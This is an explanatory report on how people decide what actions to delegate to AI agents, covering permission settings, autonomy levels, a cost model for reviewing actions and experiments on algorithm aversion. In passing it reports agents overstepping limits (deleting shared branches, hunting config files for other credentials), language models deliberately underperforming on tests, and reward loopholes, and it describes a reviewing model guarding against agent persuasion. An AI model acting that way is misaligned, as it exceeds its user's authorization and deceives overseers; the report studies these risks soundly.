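# Trust in AI agents that act: how people decide what to delegate

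## What it means to let an AI agent act for you

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, sending messages, filling in forms or paying for things. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent more formally as a software system that includes one or more AI models, operates within an environment and takes actions there. An advisory system may run on the same model, but it gives an answer or a recommendation and leaves the action to the person. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic now offer agents to the general public, so people with no training in automation must decide which actions an agent may take by itself, which it must ask about and which it may never take.

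Suppose a traveller has to reach Madrid a day later than planned and asks an advisory system for help. It compares the departures, recommends one at 14:10 and mentions a fare difference of 80 euros. She perhaps checks the airline's own site, then changes the ticket and writes to the client she is due to meet. If the system has misread the timetable, she can catch the error at any of these steps, because nothing happens until she does it. An agent given the same request gives up the old booking, pays the 80 euros from her stored card and emails the client her new arrival time, so she discovers any such error only after the agent has acted.

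The agent's steps differ in how easily she can undo them, who sees them and how much she could lose. Searching for flights changes nothing. Buying a refundable ticket is a reversible action, meaning that she can undo its effects without unacceptable expense or effort, but buying a non-refundable one is final. The email has external visibility because it reaches someone beyond her own accounts and devices. She can send a correction, but the client will still have read the first message. The stakes are how much she loses if the action turns out wrong, which might be 80 euros for the ticket and a contract for the email. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, also lists the severity of failure and the possibility of undoing it as two characteristics of a task. It gives sending an external email as an example of an irreversible task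 and drafting one as an example of a reversible task. An action can have high stakes and still be easy to undo, like a large but refundable hotel booking. A slightly tactless note to a neighbour is hard to undo, but the stakes are low.

Overreach is an action that goes beyond what the user asked for. If the agent also moves the traveller's return flight because a longer stay now looks sensible, it has overreached, even if she would have made the same choice. Real cases tend to start with a vague request. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's account of a safety feature in its programming agent, describes a user who asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code). The agent lists the branches on the shared server, picks those that match a pattern and issues a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.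 In another case, the agent gets a login error and starts searching configuration files for other credentials it could use. Anthropic distinguishes such overeager behaviour from honest mistakes, in which the agent misjudges what an action will affect, for instance by mistaking a shared resource for a test copy.

### Competence, reliance and authority

When people say they "trust" an agent, they may mean any of three things. They may believe it is competent, as when a traveller thinks the system is good at finding flights. They may rely on it by acting on its answer, as when she books the 14:10 without checking. Or they may give it authority to act, as when she lets it spend her money and write in her name without her doing anything further.

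Believing that a system is competent, relying on its advice and giving it authority to act usually go together, so they are easy to confuse, but any one can occur without the others. A traveller may think the system is better than she is at comparing fares and still refuse to let it pay. She may rely on a recommendation she half doubts because checking it would take more time than the saving is worth. She may even give authority to an agent she thinks is mediocre, if the fare is refundable and she is about to board another plane.

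Authority, unlike the other two, requires her to judge whether the agent should have acted at all, as *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) points out. With advice, she only needs to know whether the output is right, which she must still check when the agent acts. The paper borrows from an older model of trust between people, which separates a trustee's ability from its integrity, and suggests that an agent can do well on ability by writing a polished email but badly on integrity by sending it without authorization. Making the agent more accurate does not fix the lack of authorization.

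Delegation means letting another party decide or act for you, within limits you may set. Tomašev and colleagues argue that it assigns authority and responsibility as well as dividing up work, so someone must be accountable for the outcome. If the agent gives a client the wrong arrival time, the client will blame the traveller. The limits seldom cover every case. When the traveller says "rebook my flight", someone or something has to decide whether that includes a more expensive fare class.

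### The settings users choose among

In current products the user fixes those limits through a menu of settings. The names vary between companies and can mislead.

With *approval of each action*, the agent stops before every action and shows a permission prompt, a request to allow or deny that one action. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, which covers an agent that works inside a web browser, calls this "Manually approve". In one version, the user can allow the action once, allow everything on that website, or deny the action. In another, the agent first presents a plan that names the sites it proposes to visit. Once the user approves the plan, the agent works within it but still asks before sensitive steps such as downloading a file. Both versions require the user's attention, and the effort of checking is central to the theory of when to delegate.

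*Auto-approve* means that the agent acts without asking the user first. In the browser agent, this setting is called "Skip all approvals", and Anthropic advises it only for someone who completely trusts every action, file and app involved in the task. Auto-approve can also cover only part of the work. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code, the company's programming agent, has a mode that lets it edit, move and delete files in the project folder without asking.

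In automated review, a second model checks each action and allows it, blocks it or passes it to the user. Anthropic's browser menu confusingly labels this "Automatically approve". In Claude Code, the reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the reviewer to allow an action. The reviewer treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. After a block, the agent looks for a safer route, and after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision returns to the user. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, also lets the user answer approval requests in person or send eligible ones to a reviewer agent. Anthropic made automated review the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its paid plans from August 14, 2026 (*Auto mode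 is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

*Standing rules* let the user decide in advance whether a kind of action is allowed, requires asking first or is never allowed. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four levels for apps that a user has connected, such as an email account. ChatGPT can always ask first; read freely but ask before changing anything; carry out low-risk actions without asking; or, for some apps, take every supported action. OpenAI says an action may need extra review if it can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be difficult to undo. These criteria are close to external visibility and irreversibility, with privacy added. The company also sets some rules that the user cannot override. Anthropic's browser guide lists purchases and permanent deletions as prohibited even if the user has permitted them, so under that list the traveller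 could have the agent find her flight but would have to pay for it herself.

A *sandbox* is an isolated workspace that limits what an action can touch once it runs. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, the sandbox sets technical boundaries, and the approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask before crossing them. By default, Codex can read files, edit inside the project folder and run routine commands there, and it asks when it needs to go further. A sandbox suits programming, where much of the work stays in one folder. It does little for the traveller, whose task consists of contacting an airline and a client. Anthropic similarly says of its own sandbox that anything requiring network access breaks the isolation.

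Users combine these settings. A programmer might keep the agent in a sandbox, let it edit freely there, make it ask before contacting any outside server, and forbid it to access the folder that holds passwords. Users choose separately what the agent can access and when it has to ask, and they may want to tighten one setting if they loosen the other.

### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They argue that this is a design choice, separate from how capable the agent is. A highly capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it is highly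 autonomous if it runs unsupervised in the background all day.

Their scale has five levels. The last column below applies each to the flight.

| Level | User's role | Division of work | The rebooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs; the agent helps on request | She searches, and the agent explains a fare rule when she asks |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over at any time | The agent compares flights while she writes to the client |
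| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for preferences and expertise | The agent asks whether price or arrival time matters more, then proposes an itinerary |
| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only when stuck or before consequential actions | The agent picks a flight and asks her to confirm payment |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything; the user can watch and switch it off | She reads in the log that it has paid and written to the client |

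In Feng and colleagues' scheme, the consultant is the human, and the agent runs the project. Other scales use the same role names for the AI. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, uses *consultant* for an AI that contributes only when a person calls on it.

The step from level 3 to level 4 matters most for permission settings. Feng and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that is writing a report on the economic effects of generative AI. At level 3, the agent may ask the user what the report should be like. At level 4, it chooses a casual document in bullet points and asks the user to approve or reject that plan, so the user keeps a veto but the agent frames the choice. They think level 4 suits work with many low-stakes decisions. They leave open how to keep users from approving requests without checking them, and how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential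 enough to ask about. For high-stakes work that requires expertise, they favour level 1. They see a case for level 5 mainly in closed environments, where errors cannot reach the outside world, or where developers can show that human intervention makes the result worse.

The essay makes an argument about design. It proposes measuring an agent's level by adding human help until the agent passes a test, but it reports no trial of this method and has no data on which role users prefer. The levels don't exactly match the menus. Someone who approves every action is not an "approver" in the essay's sense, because an agent that must always ask ranks lower on the scale. Automated review is also hard to place. It takes the user out of most decisions, which raises autonomy as Feng and colleagues define it, but something still checks each step. One user can have several roles within a single task, as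 an observer while the agent searches for flights and an approver when it wants to pay.

Researchers have debated that last difficulty for decades. In the early 1990s Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory argued that the dominant style of computing, direct manipulation, put too much on users, who had to start every task and monitor every event. In a 1994 article, quoted in Elon University's collection of predictions, she proposed software agents that would learn from their users and serve as personal assistants. Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland defended direct manipulation, in which people work on visible objects through quick, reversible steps and see each effect at once. The two debated in public in 1997, and Shneiderman and Maes (1997) published excerpts. According to the press release for one of the host conferences, CHI 97 (1997), Shneiderman's side held that most people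 want control and a sense of accomplishment. Maes also warned, in *Intelligent Software*, that people may find it hard to trust an agent that somebody else has instructed, which describes most agents on sale today. Automation researchers had meanwhile developed graded scales, beginning, as *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) recounts, with Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for the remote control of undersea equipment. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) then argued that designers should choose a level for each function rather than for the system as a whole. They separated gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out, so a system could be highly automated in the first three and leave the last to a person, as the advisory system in the flight example does.

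Several kinds of evidence bear on how people make these choices, and each covers a different part of "trust". Researchers use theory to work out when delegation is worthwhile. Incentivized experiments show what people delegate when their choices change what they or others earn, usually in simple games. In controlled studies, people use working agents or respond to realistic prompts, but the samples are often small or the tasks invented. Usage records, logged by deployed products, show the authority people actually grant but seldom their reasons. Surveys collect beliefs and intentions. Interviews provide reasons and failure reports describe accidents, but neither source shows how common these are.

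## Theory: when to delegate and when to check

When the traveller lets an agent change her flight, she saves time but accepts some chance that it will do the wrong thing. Economists study this kind of trade-off as the principal–agent problem. A principal, such as a shop owner, hands work to an agent, such as a manager, whose aims differ from hers and whose efforts she cannot fully observe. She can tie the manager's pay to results or watch him more closely, but either remedy takes money or time. Tomašev and colleagues, who apply the idea to AI, think that most current systems arguably have no hidden agenda. They trace the mismatch in aims to training, where a developer may set an imperfect objective or the system may find a loophole that scores well but defeats the developer's purpose. They also cite controlled experiments in which language models deliberately underperformed on tests, so users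 can't assume that an agent is acting in good faith.

The traveller cannot motivate software with a commission, so she can only limit what it does and check its work. Checking takes time and attention, and for some tasks it may take more than delegating saves. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that in critical fields, monitoring an AI agent could be so expensive that using a human would be cheaper.

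### Acting, asking or doing nothing

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, treated the choice between acting and holding back as a calculation. He wanted to combine the automated assistants that Maes favoured with the direct manipulation that Shneiderman defended. His test case was LookOut, a program that read each email its user opened and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on the estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked whether she wanted help, or opened her calendar and filled in a draft appointment.

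Call that probability p. Let b be the benefit of a wanted action compared with doing nothing, and c the cost of an unwanted one. Acting has the higher expected value when p × b is greater than (1 − p) × c, so the program should act once p passes a threshold:

p* = c / (b + c)

Horvitz writes this using four utilities, each between zero and one, and b and c are the differences between them. As an invented example, suppose a wanted action is worth $20. If an unwanted one costs $5, the program should act whenever p is above 20%. If an unwanted one costs $500, p has to exceed 96%. Horvitz notes that the threshold rises when the user is deep in other work, because an unwanted action then does more damage, and falls when the user is in a hurry, because doing nothing is then worse.

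The program can also ask the user before acting. A question always costs a little, but it prevents an unwanted action, so Horvitz uses two thresholds for the probability that the user wants the action. The program does nothing below the lower threshold, asks between the two, and acts without asking above the upper one. If a question costs $0.33 and always gets the right answer, the upper threshold in the example is 93.4% when a mistake costs $5 and 99.93% when a mistake costs $500. LookOut's users could set both thresholds, much as users of current agents choose when the agent must ask.

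LookOut's mistakes were easy to correct because the user saw a draft appointment, which she could edit before saving or close. When the program could not work out the day of a meeting, it displayed the whole week, in line with Horvitz's principle that an uncertain system should do less and do it correctly, to avoid "costly undoing or backtracking". An agent that pays for a ticket can't rely on the user to correct a draft. Horvitz's analysis also has no separate term for the user answering the system's question wrongly, and a user who clicks "allow" forty times a day will sometimes give the wrong answer.

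### When a check pays

Both gaps can be filled with a little more arithmetic. Suppose that an agent is about to act and the user can review the action first. Six quantities matter:

- e, the chance that the action is wrong
- h, the chance that the reviewer catches a wrong action
- L, the loss if a wrong action stands
- d, the chance that someone later notices a wrong action and undoes it
- u, the cost of undoing it
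- r, the cost of the review

A wrong action that nobody stops costs L if it stands and u if someone undoes it, which averages (1 − d)L + d·u. Without a review, the user expects to lose e times that amount. A review prevents the share h of the loss and costs r every time, including all the times when the action was fine. It pays when

e × h × [(1 − d)L + d·u] > r

If the reviewer catches every error and nobody can undo an error, this becomes e × L > r, which is Horvitz's boundary between asking and acting.

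In this invented example, an agent gets 2% of its actions wrong, an error that isn't undone costs $500, and undoing one costs $5. A review costs $0.33, or roughly 40 seconds of a reviewer's time at $30 an hour. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors saves 0.02 × 0.8 × $500 = $8.00 per review when nothing can be undone. If someone notices and undoes 90% of errors, the average error costs $54.50, and the same review saves $0.87. The table shows the savings before subtracting the $0.33 review cost.

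| | Nothing can be undone (d = 0) | 90% of errors noticed and undone (d = 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer catches 80% of errors | $8.00 | $0.87 |
| Reviewer catches 5% of errors | $0.50 | $0.05 |

The careful reviewer should check both kinds of action. The inattentive reviewer should check only the irreversible one, and she gains just 17 cents by doing so. With these figures, reviewing the irreversible action breaks even at a catch rate of about 3%, while reviewing the reversible one breaks even at about 30%. Whether a review is worthwhile therefore depends heavily on the catch rate, which researchers have measured in experiments on approval prompts.

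The quantity d is easy to overestimate, because it requires someone to notice the error as well as a way to reverse it. A refundable ticket for the wrong day does not help a traveller who discovers the mistake at the airport. Undoing a command also may not undo its consequences. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) gives the example of restoring a file on one's own computer, which does not retract a version already made public. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which sorts agents' actions into five classes of reversibility, notes that actions one can compensate for afterwards may still waste time or hurt people before the compensation arrives. In the formula, such harm belongs in u, which may then be far more than $5.

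Practical guidance tends to treat reversibility as a strict rule. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), irreversible actions such as deleting files, sending emails and making purchases always warrant approval, and reversible ones generally do not. Under the formula, irreversibility strengthens the case for review but does not always justify it. With the careful reviewer and the error rate above, an irreversible purchase is worth reviewing only if a mistake would cost more than about $21. A user who has to approve every $3 purchase spends more on reviews than she saves, and she may have less attention left for a $500 one.

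### What the formula leaves out

Some people want to make a decision themselves even when doing so wouldn't improve the result. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (2025) describes decisions by algorithm as giving up control in exchange for a better outcome. If having the final say is worth v to the traveller, the net burden of a review falls from r to r − v. When v is larger than r, she should review every action, even if she never catches an error. Laboratory experiments have measured this preference by letting people pay to keep control.

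L covers the user's own losses, and other people's only if she chooses to count them, so a selfish user will check too little. If the agent sends the client the wrong arrival time, the client may wait an hour at a station without having agreed to deal with an agent. *When Agents Act Unwatched* argues that people outside the delegation need their own way to dispute what an agent did. For instance, a customer should be able to get a record corrected without access to an employee's agent.

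The formula also treats each action separately, but one misunderstanding can cause errors in a whole series. Suppose an agent has to make 100 payments and there is a 2% chance that it has misread the instruction behind all of them. The expected loss is $1,000, the same as if each payment had a separate 2% chance of error. Separate errors would usually cost about that much in total, but the shared misunderstanding has a 98% chance of costing nothing and a 2% chance of costing $50,000. If catching the error in the first payment stops the rest, a careful review of that payment reduces the expected loss by $800, and reviewing the other 99 adds little.

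Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, extended Horvitz's approach to such chains of actions. They first watched eight people supervise working agents and found a common sequence. People looked at the end result, searched from the beginning for the first mistake if something was wrong, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the later steps. The researchers built a model on this sequence, in which every step after an error counts as wrong. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time has a 35% chance of finishing ten steps correctly, so a single check at the end will usually turn up a failure and start a long search. Checking each step avoids the search but takes up the user's time. The model works backwards from the last step to find, for every possible starting point, the next check that minimises the expected time to finish the task correctly.

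In a simulated test with 48 people, checks placed by Zhou and colleagues' model cut completion time by 13.54% compared with one check at the end. This supports checking along the way, but only for errors that people can repair. The researchers measure every consequence in seconds, so an email to the wrong client is no worse in their model than a wrong click that takes equally long to fix. They also assume that a user who checks will recognise an error, although participants in their pilot failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials.

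Finally, the user does not know e and has to estimate it from the agent's record, which is unreliable when the record is short. If she starts out thinking every error rate equally likely and then sees 48 correct actions in a row, her estimate is 2%, but she cannot rule out a true rate of 5%. Early checks are therefore worth more than the formula implies, because they also improve her estimate of e. Zhou and colleagues suggest updating the estimate in this way after each success or failure, starting from the agent's scores on standard tests. An estimate based on one kind of task may not hold for a new kind, so *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends more scrutiny for actions the agent has not taken before in the same setting.

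### What trust adds to the calculation

In *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000) call trust "the mental counter-part of delegation", the set of beliefs that leads someone to rely on another party. She believes that the other party is competent, that it is disposed to do what she needs, and that she is better off relying on it than not. Her estimate of the probability of success follows from these beliefs and from her view of the circumstances. The economist Oliver Williamson argued that in commerce the word "trust" adds nothing to the calculation of risk. Castelfranchi and Falcone agree that he would be right if trust were only a probability.

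In their formal version, the degree of trust is the product of three estimates: that the other party is able to do the task, that it will actually do it, and that conditions will allow it to succeed. If someone puts each at 95%, the degree of trust is about 86%. They argue against Williamson that two parties with the same overall figure can call for different decisions. One agent might fail 2% of the time because it confuses two airports, and another might fail equally often because it buys extras nobody requested. If the losses are equal, e and L are the same for both. But the traveller can deal with the first problem by typing the airport code, while the second requires a spending limit, and she may well decide not to use that agent at all.

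Castelfranchi and Falcone also add a threshold of acceptable damage, above which a person will refuse the risk however unlikely the loss and however large the gain. In the checking formula, by contrast, a small enough e can always make L irrelevant. The threshold resembles a standing rule that an agent may never do a certain thing, and such a rule is easier to defend when the user is unsure of e. They also argue that a person should stop collecting evidence about the other party when gathering more would not be worth it, and that someone who trusts too little wastes time on controls and passes up useful help.

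They wrote mainly about trustees with goals and beliefs of their own, so the theory needs some adjustment to apply to software. It is hard to judge whether an AI agent is "willing", but the traveller can ask the simpler question of whether it tends to stay within what she asked for.

### Why acting should take more trust than advising

The traveller can judge advice before it has any effect, and checking it takes little extra effort. She has to visit the airline's site to follow a recommendation, so she does part of the work of checking anyway. With an agent, checking before it acts is an extra step that she must choose to take.

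An agent can also act without authorization, which raises its error rate, e. Suppose that an adviser and an agent each pick the wrong flight 2% of the time, and that the agent also oversteps its instructions in 3% of cases, independently of whether it picks the right flight. About 5% of the agent's actions are then wrong. A user who judges the agent by its record as an adviser will estimate e at 2% and check too little. The argument for requiring more trust in an agent than in an adviser is weaker for a person who follows every recommendation without reading it, because the adviser's errors take effect almost as surely as the agent's.

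Information systems researchers distinguish advisory algorithms, which only recommend, from performative algorithms, which carry out the task. *Why Are We Averse towards Algorithms?* (Jussupow, Benbasat and Heinzl, 2020) reviews 84 experiments from 29 publications on algorithm aversion, the reluctance to use an algorithm even where it performs better than a person. The factors it lists as influencing aversion include the algorithm's agency, which covers this distinction, its performance, and the involvement of humans. *An Integrative Perspective on Algorithm Aversion and Appreciation in Decision-Making* (Jussupow, Benbasat and Heinzl, 2024) describes a split in the literature between findings that people reject decisions by algorithms more often than decisions by humans and findings that many people prefer an algorithm's advice to a human's.

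That pattern fits the theory, but the evidence is indirect. Each comparison is between an algorithm and a human, and studies of advice often use different tasks from studies of decisions. To isolate the effect of acting, an experiment must use the same system and task throughout and vary only whether the system advises or acts.

Authorization is hard to settle in advance because instructions are incomplete. Falcone and Castelfranchi, in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (1999), distinguish closed delegation, in which the client specifies every step, from open delegation, in which she names a result and leaves the method to the helper. Open delegation is often unavoidable, since the client may not know enough about local conditions to specify the steps, but it lets the helper depart from the request. In "overhelp", the helper does more than the client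 asked, like the agent that also moves the return flight. In "critical help", it gets the result by changing the plan, for instance by booking a train to Madrid. Falcone and Castelfranchi consider such initiative valuable and sometimes necessary, but they accept that a more intelligent and autonomous helper is more likely to do something the client did not expect. A more capable agent may therefore overreach more often, even if it picks better flights.

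They separate the task from the job of verifying it, which the client can keep, pass to the helper, pass to a third party or leave to nobody. Current permission settings offer similar choices. A user who approves each action keeps the checking, one who turns on automated review passes it to a second model, and one who auto-approves actions and never looks at the results afterward leaves it to the agent or to nobody. The formula applies in each case, with different values of h and r. A reviewing model may cost almost nothing per action, which makes frequent checks affordable. But if it shares the agent's misunderstandings, its catch rate will be lowest for the errors that matter most.

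### Predictions

The theory describes what would pay, and people may not behave that way. It does give several expectations to compare with their behaviour.

People should delegate reversible actions more readily than irreversible ones, and the difference should grow with the stakes. For the careful reviewer above, being able to undo 90% of errors cuts the value of a check by $7.13 when an error costs $500, but by only $0.65 when it costs $50. If people respond to reversibility and stakes separately, they will check too many trivial actions or too few serious ones. People should also check more often when others will see the action, at least if they care about harm to others or their own reputation.

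People should want more control over a system that acts than over an equally accurate one that advises. They should also object to an unauthorized action even if it turned out well, because it is still evidence of the agent's disposition. If they value making decisions, they will keep some for themselves even when delegating would earn them more.

A run of good results should lower the user's estimate of e and lead her to loosen control, mainly for the kinds of action she has already seen. At an error rate of 2%, 49 of every 50 approval prompts concern an action that was fine, so she gets little reward for reading them closely. If she therefore catches a smaller share of the errors, reviewing only the irreversible, expensive actions could prevent more harm than reviewing every action.

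## Laboratory experiments on delegating a decision or keeping it

Incentivized experiments let researchers calculate what each person would have earned by keeping a decision or delegating it, and so find out whether people keep decisions they would do better to hand over. Researchers set a task with a correct answer, such as a forecast, and pay participants for accuracy. Before the paid rounds, participants choose whether to be paid for their own answers or those of a delegate, which may be an algorithm or another person. In some experiments they first see how well the delegate has done. A participant who keeps the task and earns $1.38 when the delegate would have earned her $1.78 has given up 40 cents. The sums are usually this small, so the results are weak evidence of how people would treat a $500 mistake.

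### One experiment, step by step

Those earnings are the averages from an experiment in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), the paper that most later work on the subject starts from. In the first of its five studies, 361 people at a University of Pennsylvania laboratory played a business school's admissions officer.

1. The participant learns that she will predict how successful real past applicants were on the course, as a percentile among their classmates, from details such as test scores and work experience. She also learns that analysts have built a statistical model from the same kind of data.
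2. The researchers put her in one of four groups at random. One group makes 15 unpaid practice forecasts and sees the true results, another sees the model's forecasts and the true results, a third sees both sets, and the fourth skips the practice.
3. The researchers announce ten more forecasts, each paying $1 if it falls within five percentiles of the truth.
4. She chooses whether her own forecasts or the model's will determine her pay for all ten.
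5. She makes the ten forecasts whichever she chose, gets no feedback, and then rates her confidence in the model and in herself.

Participants in every group would have earned more with the model, but those who had seen it perform chose it less often than those who had not, even when they had just watched it outperform them. The test statistics imply a correlation of about 0.38 between watching both forecasters and choosing against the model (0 means no link and 1 a perfect one). In three later studies, two of which used forecasts of airline traffic, the correlation ranged from 0.12 to 0.23. Confidence in the model averaged about 3.1 on a five-point scale among people who had not seen its forecasts and 2.6 among those who had. Seeing their own errors did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves.

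It was reasonable to lose some confidence in the model. At $1 per success, earnings of $1.78 mean that it came close enough on fewer than two forecasts in ten, so anyone who had expected near-perfection should have revised that opinion. The mistake was switching to a forecaster with a worse record. The effect could be weaker for an agent that gets 98% of its actions right, because its user would see far fewer failures.

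The participant also gives up less than the user of an agent does. She commits to all ten forecasts in advance and can't veto any of them, much like someone who turns on auto-approve, but the model can only produce a number, so it can't overreach. Her choice therefore shows whether she will rely on the model's competence, but is weak evidence of whether she would give it authority.

### Choosing between a human and a machine

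In three studies reported in *Rise of the machines*, Candrian and Scherer (2022) found that people preferred to delegate decisions to an AI rather than to a human, especially when the decision could lead to losses. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people simply disliked machines. They drew on research into social risk, the risk that comes from depending on another person's choices. Making the delegate's decision process transparent increased delegation to humans but not to the AI.

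The effect of possible losses is in dispute. Bizer and Filiz (2024), in *Casting out the devil with beelzebub*, found that people were less willing to choose an algorithm over a human expert when they could lose money, even though the algorithm was demonstrably better. The two results conflict, so it would be unwise to assume that the prospect of a loss makes people either more or less willing to use machines.

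An experiment on delegated investing at the University of Mannheim, published in 2022, gave people more time to learn about both delegates, a human fund manager and an algorithm. In each of 12 sessions, the student with the highest score on a test of finance and numeracy became the manager. The other students, 102 in all, were investors. For each of ten rounds, they had to choose either the manager or the algorithm to invest for them, and their pay depended on the results.

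A round consisted of six investments, each either in a bond that always paid €3 or in a stock that paid €5 or €1. The stock had a 70% chance of paying €5 in a good round and a 30% chance in a bad round, and nobody knew in advance which kind of round it was. The algorithm calculated the probabilities from the payouts so far and bought whichever asset had the higher expected return. It earned €0.58 more per round than the human managers, or about 3%.

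When the algorithm and the human manager charged the same fee, 56% of investors chose the algorithm in the first round. That share fell to 44% by the fourth round and rose to 63% in the last two. Very few investors had a strong preference. At the outset, only 13% would have paid €1 more for the human and 15% for the algorithm. Investors did not punish the algorithm's errors significantly more than the manager's. The experiment could detect an overall preference of about ten percentage points but might have missed a smaller one.

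The Mannheim investors could watch every decision the delegates made, but they tended to choose delegates who had been lucky and showed no significant response to skill. The researchers had split each delegate's earnings into skill (choosing the asset with the better expected return) and luck (how the stock then happened to pay). Users who loosen control after an agent's run of good results may likewise be responding to luck.

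A larger market experiment also found no general dislike of algorithms. Holzmeister and colleagues (2022), in *Delegation Decisions in Finance*, let clients hand investments to an algorithm or to finance professionals. Clients delegated most readily to the algorithm, less readily to professionals whose pay was aligned with the client's interests, and least readily to professionals on a fixed payment. Principal–agent theory would predict the preference for professionals with aligned pay. The algorithm may have appealed to clients partly because pay doesn't influence its decisions.

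### Paying to keep a decision, or to be rid of it

People also hold on to decisions when the only possible delegate is another person. In an experiment in *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014), participants could bet either that they would answer a quiz question correctly or that a partner would answer a different one correctly. They also estimated the chance of each. Someone who only wanted to maximise expected earnings would bet on whichever person they thought more likely to be right.

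Given their own estimates, participants should have bet on themselves in 56.4% of decisions, but they did so in 64.9%. Overconfidence can't explain this gap because the 56.4% is calculated from what participants believed. Owens and colleagues call the gap the control premium and calculate that the average participant would give up 8% to 15% of expected earnings to control her own payoff. At a premium of 10%, for instance, someone who thinks her partner has a 60% chance of being right would still bet on herself if she thought her own chance was above 54%.

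Overconfidence also leads people to keep control of decisions. In the 2012 version of *The Control Premium*, participants were 20% more likely to choose control than people with accurate beliefs who cared only about earnings would have been. Only the control premium could explain 34% of that difference, and overconfidence explained some of the rest. Feedback might make a user less overconfident, but a user who simply enjoys choosing her own flights isn't making an error that feedback could correct.

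Betting on one's own quiz answer reflects both a desire for control and pride in one's knowledge. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) developed a method for measuring the value of a decision right separately from its practical benefit. A large majority of their participants valued the right to decide at more than it could earn them. In the theory of checking, this extra value is the quantity v, the worth of having the final say.

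*Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* attributes both these findings and the reluctance to use algorithms to a wish for authorship, meaning that people want a part in producing the result. Its evidence includes a later experiment by Dietvorst and his colleagues, in which people would use an algorithm that forecast far better than they did only if they could slightly influence the result. If authorship matters, a user might accept an agent's itinerary more readily after changing one detail, even if the change improves nothing.

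Some people, however, will pay to avoid deciding. In *Motives for Delegating Financial Decisions*, Freer, Friedman and Weidenholzer (2024) recruited 589 people in the United Kingdom online and gave them investment choices at three levels of difficulty. The trivial choice was between a lottery that paid 100 tokens if a coin landed heads and one that paid the same for tails. The simple choice was among six lotteries with different risks and returns, and the complex choice was how to divide money among those six. At each level, participants could make the last decision themselves or pay 10 pence or £1 to copy one of five earlier investors.

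No one can be better than anyone else at the trivial choice, so a person who cares only about money should never pay for help with it. About half the participants paid anyway. The share who paid was no higher for the simple choice than for the trivial one, but it was about 11 percentage points higher for the complex choice. Freer and colleagues infer that some people delegate because a complex decision takes more effort, but that many others want to shift blame, a term they use broadly to include avoiding regret and avoiding decisions in general.

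That inference depends on ruling out other motives, and some participants may have clicked the option merely because it was there. Freer and colleagues looked separately at the 340 people whose choices were consistent, meaning that anyone who delegated an easier task also delegated the harder ones. About 30% of this group delegated the trivial choice, 56% the simple one and 81% the complex one. The steep rise proves little, because under this definition the rates cannot fall as the tasks get harder. But the definition does not explain why 30% paid to avoid a coin toss.

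For these people v is negative. The result may differ from the quiz experiment because people can be good at a quiz, whereas with a coin toss they can only regret their call. The traveller may likewise want to choose her hotel but be glad to let the agent pick between two identical airport shuttles.

The fee was not good value for most participants. On the complex task, a typical participant lost less than 10 pence through poor choices, so even a perfect expert could not have earned back the lower fee. When the display included past earnings, the most popular expert was the one who had earned the most, £8.50, even though that expert's decisions had a low quality rating and the instructions warned that earnings were mostly due to chance. The Mannheim investors also followed luck, so people seem to make this mistake with both human and algorithmic delegates.

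### Choosing which cases to hand over

The experiments so far ask people to hand over a whole block of decisions or a single one. Users of AI agents more often split the work, letting the agent take some actions and handling the rest themselves. In *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019) tested how well people make that split.

Researchers asked 449 online workers to classify 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects, choosing one of ten labels for each and earning 5 cents per correct answer. The AI, an image classifier, got 77 of the 100 right. Some participants worked alone, and others could pass any photograph to the AI, whose accuracy they knew from the start. The researchers also calculated what the score would have been if the AI had delegated to people instead. In this calculation, the AI answered most photographs itself and passed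 on those where its estimated chance of being right was below the average human accuracy. The human answers came from a third group, who had worked without any AI.

| Who does the work | Photographs classified correctly |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People, who can pass photographs to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI, which can pass photographs to people | 87.0% |
| Perfect division of the work | 89.9% |

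Being able to delegate to the AI raised people's scores by 2.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. They would have scored higher by delegating every time. When the AI delegated to people instead, scores were ten points higher than the AI's alone, and 143 of the 146 human-AI pairs did at least as well as the AI alone. Fügener and colleagues' 2022 article also concludes that combining people with the AI improves on the AI alone only when the AI delegates.

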